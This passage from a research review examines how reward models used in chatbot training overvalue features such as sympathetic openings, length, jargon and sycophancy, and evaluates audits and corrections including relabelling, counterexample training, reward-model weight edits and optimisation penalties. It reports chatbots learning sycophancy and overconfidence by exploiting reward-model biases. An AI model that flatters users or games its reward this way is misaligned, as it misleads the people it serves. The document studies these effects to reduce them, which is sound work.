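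*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search the labels too. The method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network then breaks these differences down into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. Across several datasets, these features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

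Two of their findings relate to sympathy. Among Reddit users, answers that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won 10 percentage points more often. In Community Alignment, answers with practical steps won 17 points more often than those with abstract advice about mindset. On this scale, the lean in the worked example would be about 6 points, because an answer wins 53% of the time when it has the sympathetic opening and 47% when its rival has it.

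The method lists only features on which the two answers in a pair differ, so it also shows which preferences a dataset could be used to measure. In the worked example, mixed pairs in the class make up 0.19% of all comparisons, so the method is unlikely to give them one of its 32 features. Developers would need to run the analysis only on questions from people in distress, with many more mixed pairs than usual.

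As Movva and colleagues acknowledge, these are correlations, though a reward model could learn them all the same.

### Auditing the finished model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for researchers who have access only to the chatbot. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma and grief, loneliness and attachment, neutral requests for information, and messages on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, and a second run leaves out the system prompt.

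The audit then counts phrases of unconditional validation, hedges and clinical language in the answers, and records how early the first validating sentence appears. A classifier sorts sentences into validation, questions and redirection to coping strategies or outside help. An answer with V validating sentences and R redirecting sentences has a validation-to-redirection ratio of (V + 1)/(R + 1), so an answer with three validating sentences and one that suggests a helpline scores 2. The measure closest to the worked example is the share of answers whose first sentence acknowledges the user's feelings.

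The models chosen for the pilot were three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available chatbot: one after training on example answers, one after DPO, and one after further training with automatically checkable rewards. All three share a base model, which removes one source of differences. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for new comparisons in the DPO stage, so the pilot could detect an emotional style passing from a judge model to its student. But it could miss part of that effect, because GPT-4o also wrote some of the example answers, so the first version may already have the style.

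The pilot first checks that the measures are reliable, then that they rise and fall together as the hypothesis predicts. It combines up to eight of them into one score and tests whether the difference between distress and neutral prompts varies across the three versions. To count as a success, the result must have |d| > 0.3, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, and remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

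The worked example would fall short of that threshold. A rise in sympathetic openings from 5% to 8.3% is 3.3 percentage points, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no measure at these rates is about 25 points, so

d = 3.3/25 ≈ 0.13.

The rate would have to rise to nearly 14% to reach the threshold of 0.3. The stronger optimisation in the earlier calculation, at a KL of 50, produces a rate of 14.9%, which would exceed the threshold if the audit measured only openings. The combined score makes detection harder if little else about the answers changes. If the eight measures have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a change of 0.13 in the opening alone would change the combined score by about 0.03. The same change in all eight would change it by 0.21, still below the threshold.

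Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because the sample is also too small. The two distress categories contain 100 prompts, which gives 500 answers per model. With that many independent answers, a simple comparison of openings would detect a rise from 5% to 8.3% about 55% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 910 answers per model, or 182 prompts with five answers each, and more if answers to the same prompt resemble one another. That is few enough that the audit could be expanded to look for small effects. As designed, it can find only a fairly large change in style, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a negative result would be weak evidence about models trained on other data.

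### Distortion or a legitimate preference?

A larger reward gap on one kind of prompt may be justified. Skywork's preference for lists in how-to guides could arise because people find numbered steps easy to follow. Sympathy is more appropriate for a frightened user than for someone converting miles, so even an ideal reward model should have a positive class-specific gap for sympathy.

Distortion is the part of the reward gap that rested raters' preferences don't account for. Suppose rested raters prefer the sympathetic version in 60% of matched pairs, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. If the reward model adds 0.53 for sympathy on these prompts and nothing on control prompts, the class-specific gap is 0.53, but only 0.12 of it is distortion. A developer who treated the whole gap as distortion would overstate the problem more than fourfold.

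Bharadwaj and colleagues use new human judgments to decide how large a preference should be. In their view, a good reward model should favour a feature about as often as people do. Their judges had not labelled the training data, so a preference specific to the original raters' working conditions would show up as a disagreement between the model and the new judges, but one that most people share would not. Their 100 pairs per feature were enough to reveal the preference for jargon, but each human rate has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points, which is too large to establish whether a 3-point difference is real.

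Groups of judges may also disagree for good reasons. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users reward jokes and informal language, while the annotators of two other datasets mark them down. Both groups may be right, since a joke may suit a forum but not an assistant. If a reward model trained on one group's labels fails to match the other's, the mismatch alone does not show which group's labels are the better guide.

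An experiment that changes only the suspected cause is more informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings made under neutral conditions with ratings made under induced stress. Inducing stress would need ethical review because it could harm people with a history of trauma. If the same kind of raters preferred the sympathetic answer 3 percentage points more often under stress, the researchers would know that stress affects the labels.

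A difference between the two sets of labels would not show which set was better. A rater under strain might understand a frightened person's needs better than a rested rater would. Deciding that takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as the views of experienced counsellors or whether users were coping better a week later. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a related point about their audit, which compares chatbots with replies from peer-support forums. People on these forums also tend to validate each other strongly, so a chatbot could seem restrained by comparison and still be effusive by clinical standards. They therefore want a second comparison with replies that follow clinical norms.

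## Can the distortion be removed?

A developer who finds a distortion can try to correct it in the labels, while training the reward model, in the finished reward model, or while optimising the chatbot. Each remedy requires different knowledge, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### Changing who labels

Mixing rater groups changes f, the fraction of labels in the prompt class that come from strained raters. In the earlier case, one strained team makes 20% of all labels but 60% of those on questions from people in distress, which gives a shift of 0.09. Assigning every prompt to a rater at random would lower f to 0.2 and the shift to 0.03. The developer could reduce the shift further by sending the distress questions to rested raters and giving the strained raters requests such as unit conversions, where their mood should make no difference.

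Rotation acts on δ, the size of each strained rater's lean. Shorter periods on disturbing material might prevent strain from building up. Both measures require a record of what raters have been working on.

Relabelling replaces suspect labels with those of an independent group. If the new group has no lean and relabels a random share q of the class, the shift falls to (1 − q) × 0.03, so reaching the tolerable shift of 0.011 requires relabelling about 64% of the class. This takes little work in the worked example, where the class contains only 2,000 comparisons. But only 190 of those are mixed pairs, so chance could still produce a shift as large as the one just removed. The new group must also not share the lean, which a judge model instructed to reward empathy could reintroduce.

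None of the four papers behind the other remedies below reports a test of mixing, rotation or relabelling. Shapira and colleagues come closest, conjecturing that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers. These raters may prefer agreement because they hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt, which independent raters would share less often. The Chatbot Arena results fit the conjecture, since its voters write their own prompts, but that dataset differs from the others in many ways. Independent labelling would do little about raters who favour agreement because it seems kind.

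### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that reward models favour jargon and vagueness more than people do, tried to train these preferences away. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They kept the original preferred answer as the preferred one. They then trained four existing reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases adding a few hundred ordinary examples.

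The reward models had disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the rewritten test pairs, and this "miscalibration" fell to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from two of the five features. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
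| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did and structured answers about as often, so there was no excess to remove. But the intervals include zero, so the increases could be due to chance.

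Overcorrection is easy with this method because the feature loses in every added pair. Suppose a reward model learns the value of sympathy from the 190 mixed pairs in the worked example, of which sympathy wins 53%, and the developer adds n pairs that differ only in sympathy and that sympathy always loses. The best-fitting bonus d satisfies

σ(d) = (0.53 × 190)/(190 + n).

Adding about 11 pairs in which sympathy loses brings d to zero. With 750, the number used for jargon, σ(d) is 0.107, and the bonus of 0.12 becomes a penalty of about 2.1. Real counterexamples would lower d less, since the preferred answer is usually better in other ways too, but they would still only lower it. If sympathy instead won half of the 750 added pairs, the bonus would shrink to about 0.02 and could not become a penalty.

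The developer must know which feature to target, have a way to detect it, and collect fresh human judgments to check whether the reward model overvalues it. RewardBench is too coarse to replace those judgments.

### Editing a finished reward model

Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and compute the score as a weighted sum, w·h, plus a constant. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights w, without retraining the model.

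It starts with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A small network learns to measure each attribute from h, using natural differences between answers and, for most attributes, deliberate rewrites. For each attribute, the method then finds the direction C in which h tends to change as the attribute becomes stronger, and reduces the weights along it:

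w′ = w − k·[(w·C)/(C·C)]·C.

At k = 1, the new score has no linear correlation with the measured attribute on the data used to find C. The method picks the k that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference labels by more than 2 percentage points.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits. This step requires answers and their scores but no new preference labels.

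Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on comparisons in which style and quality tend to conflict. The baseline in the table is the better of two retraining methods.

| Average accuracy | Original | Retraining baseline | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the hardest to interpret. The benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the much shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. A higher score could therefore reflect either correction or overcorrection. The 2-point limit protects overall accuracy but does little to protect accuracy on a small class of prompts. In the worked example, if an edit made the reward model wrong about every comparison from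 people in distress, overall accuracy would still fall by less than 2 points.

The stronger evidence comes from training chatbots. Liu and colleagues trained each of two small language models twice by reinforcement learning, once with the original version of one reward model and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Chatbot | Reward model used | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
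|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward model led to shorter answers without a clear loss of quality. Sycophancy also seemed to fall, but that result is based on only a few answers, 8 versus 4 for one chatbot and 11 versus 3 for the other.

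The method would need an eighth attribute to handle sympathetic openings. It also selects attributes by their influence on the score, but a strong influence isn't evidence of an error. Sympathy might rank first on questions from people in distress because it makes those answers better.

### A penalty during optimisation

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward during optimisation rather than changing the reward model. They want the chatbot to agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, and otherwise to stay as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary optimisation would produce. They prove that exactly one policy does this, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees.

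To keep their penalty, λ*, apart from the KL penalty λ, call it c:

c(x) = max{0, λ·ln(m₁/m₀)}.

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) for answers with and without the pattern. If m₁ is larger, subtracting c from the rewards of answers with the pattern multiplies m₁ by exp(−c/λ), which is m₀/m₁. The two averages become equal, so the pattern keeps its original rate. If m₁ is smaller, the penalty is zero because the pattern would become rarer without one.

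In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.12/λ), so

c = λ × 0.12/λ = 0.12.

A penalty equal to the reward gap keeps sympathetic openings at 5% at any strength of optimisation, because quality has the same distribution with and without sympathy. If sympathetic answers varied 5% more in quality, the penalty would have to be about 0.35 at a KL of 10, and it would change with λ.

Estimating m₁ and m₀ separately for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts in which the user holds a false belief. This penalty keeps the average agreement rate from rising, but the rate on individual prompts can still rise or fall.

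Either version needs a detector that recognises the pattern during training. Shapira and colleagues suggest a judge model, a small classifier, or a probe on the language model's internal activations. They warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes. If a detector misses a fifth of sympathetic openings in the worked example, the missed openings keep their bonus, and the rate rises to 5.7% at a KL of 10 and 7.2% at a KL of 50.

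Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Does the bias move elsewhere?

*Reward Bias Substitution* raises an objection to every remedy aimed at a single feature. Features that reward models overvalue tend to occur together, and many carry some information about quality. If a developer stops rewarding one, optimisation may favour a correlated one instead.

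The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in factual accuracy.

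It is less clear that optimisation pressure moved from one feature to another. Cautious phrases add words, so a length penalty discourages caution directly. The size of the penalty was also fixed in advance, without an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length, so the penalty may have been far larger than the bias warranted.

A correction as small as the one in the worked example should have smaller side effects, at least at the theoretical optimum. A penalty on sympathetic openings changes how often they occur but doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two sympathetic answers, or of any two blunt ones. At a KL of 10, it lowers the rate of sympathetic openings from 8.3% to 5%. With λ unchanged, the rate of any other feature in the class can move by at most 3.3 points, and only if that feature appears in all sympathetic answers and no blunt ones, or the reverse. If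 70% of blunt answers and 40% of sympathetic ones sound overconfident, overconfidence rises by 1 point. The side effects could be larger if developers train until the model has moved a set distance, because the model then moves further towards everything else the reward favours. In practice, training can also carry a habit from one kind of prompt to another, as with the goblins.

Correlated features exist on prompts similar to the worked example. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement, although the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

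The paper's other main result is a proof that no score developers compute on a fixed set of test answers can always tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and varies only the reference policy. This changes the outcome after optimisation but leaves every test score the same. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but does not show how common they are.

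In a re-test of a published correction for length, the average correlation between reward and length across all answers to one set of prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. Optimisation responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was a misleading check on the correction.

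*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward and measuring changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works it surveys reports enough to certify that a correction succeeded. Liu and colleagues come fairly close to meeting this standard. They trained two chatbots from different families, and needless length and sycophancy fell while judged quality held up. They also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to flag unsupported confidence, which a length penalty is likely to increase, but they report no results for it. Their findings show that a correction need not increase sycophancy or reduce judged quality, but do not show whether it makes a chatbot overconfident.

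### Where the pattern is the right response

A correction that helps on one kind of prompt can hurt on another. Liu and colleagues compared choosing one edit for each dataset with applying the sycophancy edit to every dataset. For one reward model, the sycophancy edit lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.4 points, while the chosen edits raised it by 9 to 31 points. For another, the sycophancy edit did better than the chosen one on two of the three. Choosing an edit for each dataset was better on average, but these benchmarks mostly test cases where the more heavily styled answer is worse, so they provide little evidence about prompts where the style is welcome.

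In the worked example, suppose a developer's classifier can't separate questions from people in distress from other emotional questions, which make up a further 8% of prompts. The developer therefore subtracts 0.12 from the reward for sympathetic openings on both groups. Assume that 5% of answers to the other emotional questions also open with sympathy, and that the reward model already scored those answers correctly. At a KL of 10, the correction prevents about 650 undeserved sympathetic openings per million prompts. It also lowers the rate on the other emotional questions from 5% to 3%, which removes about 1,600 openings that were not a problem.

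Even with a perfect classifier, developers would have to decide how much reward to subtract. Shapira and colleagues apply their penalty only where the user's belief is false, and there it makes sense to prevent any increase in agreement. But some increase in sympathy towards a frightened person is justified. In the earlier case, rested raters' preferences justify a bonus of 0.41 and the reward model gives 0.53. At a KL of 10, subtracting the undeserved 0.12 would let sympathetic openings rise from 5% to about 24%. The minimal penalty would subtract the full 0.53 and hold them at 5%, removing far more deserved sympathy than undeserved. To avoid this, developers would need to estimate rested raters' preferences to within a few percentage points.
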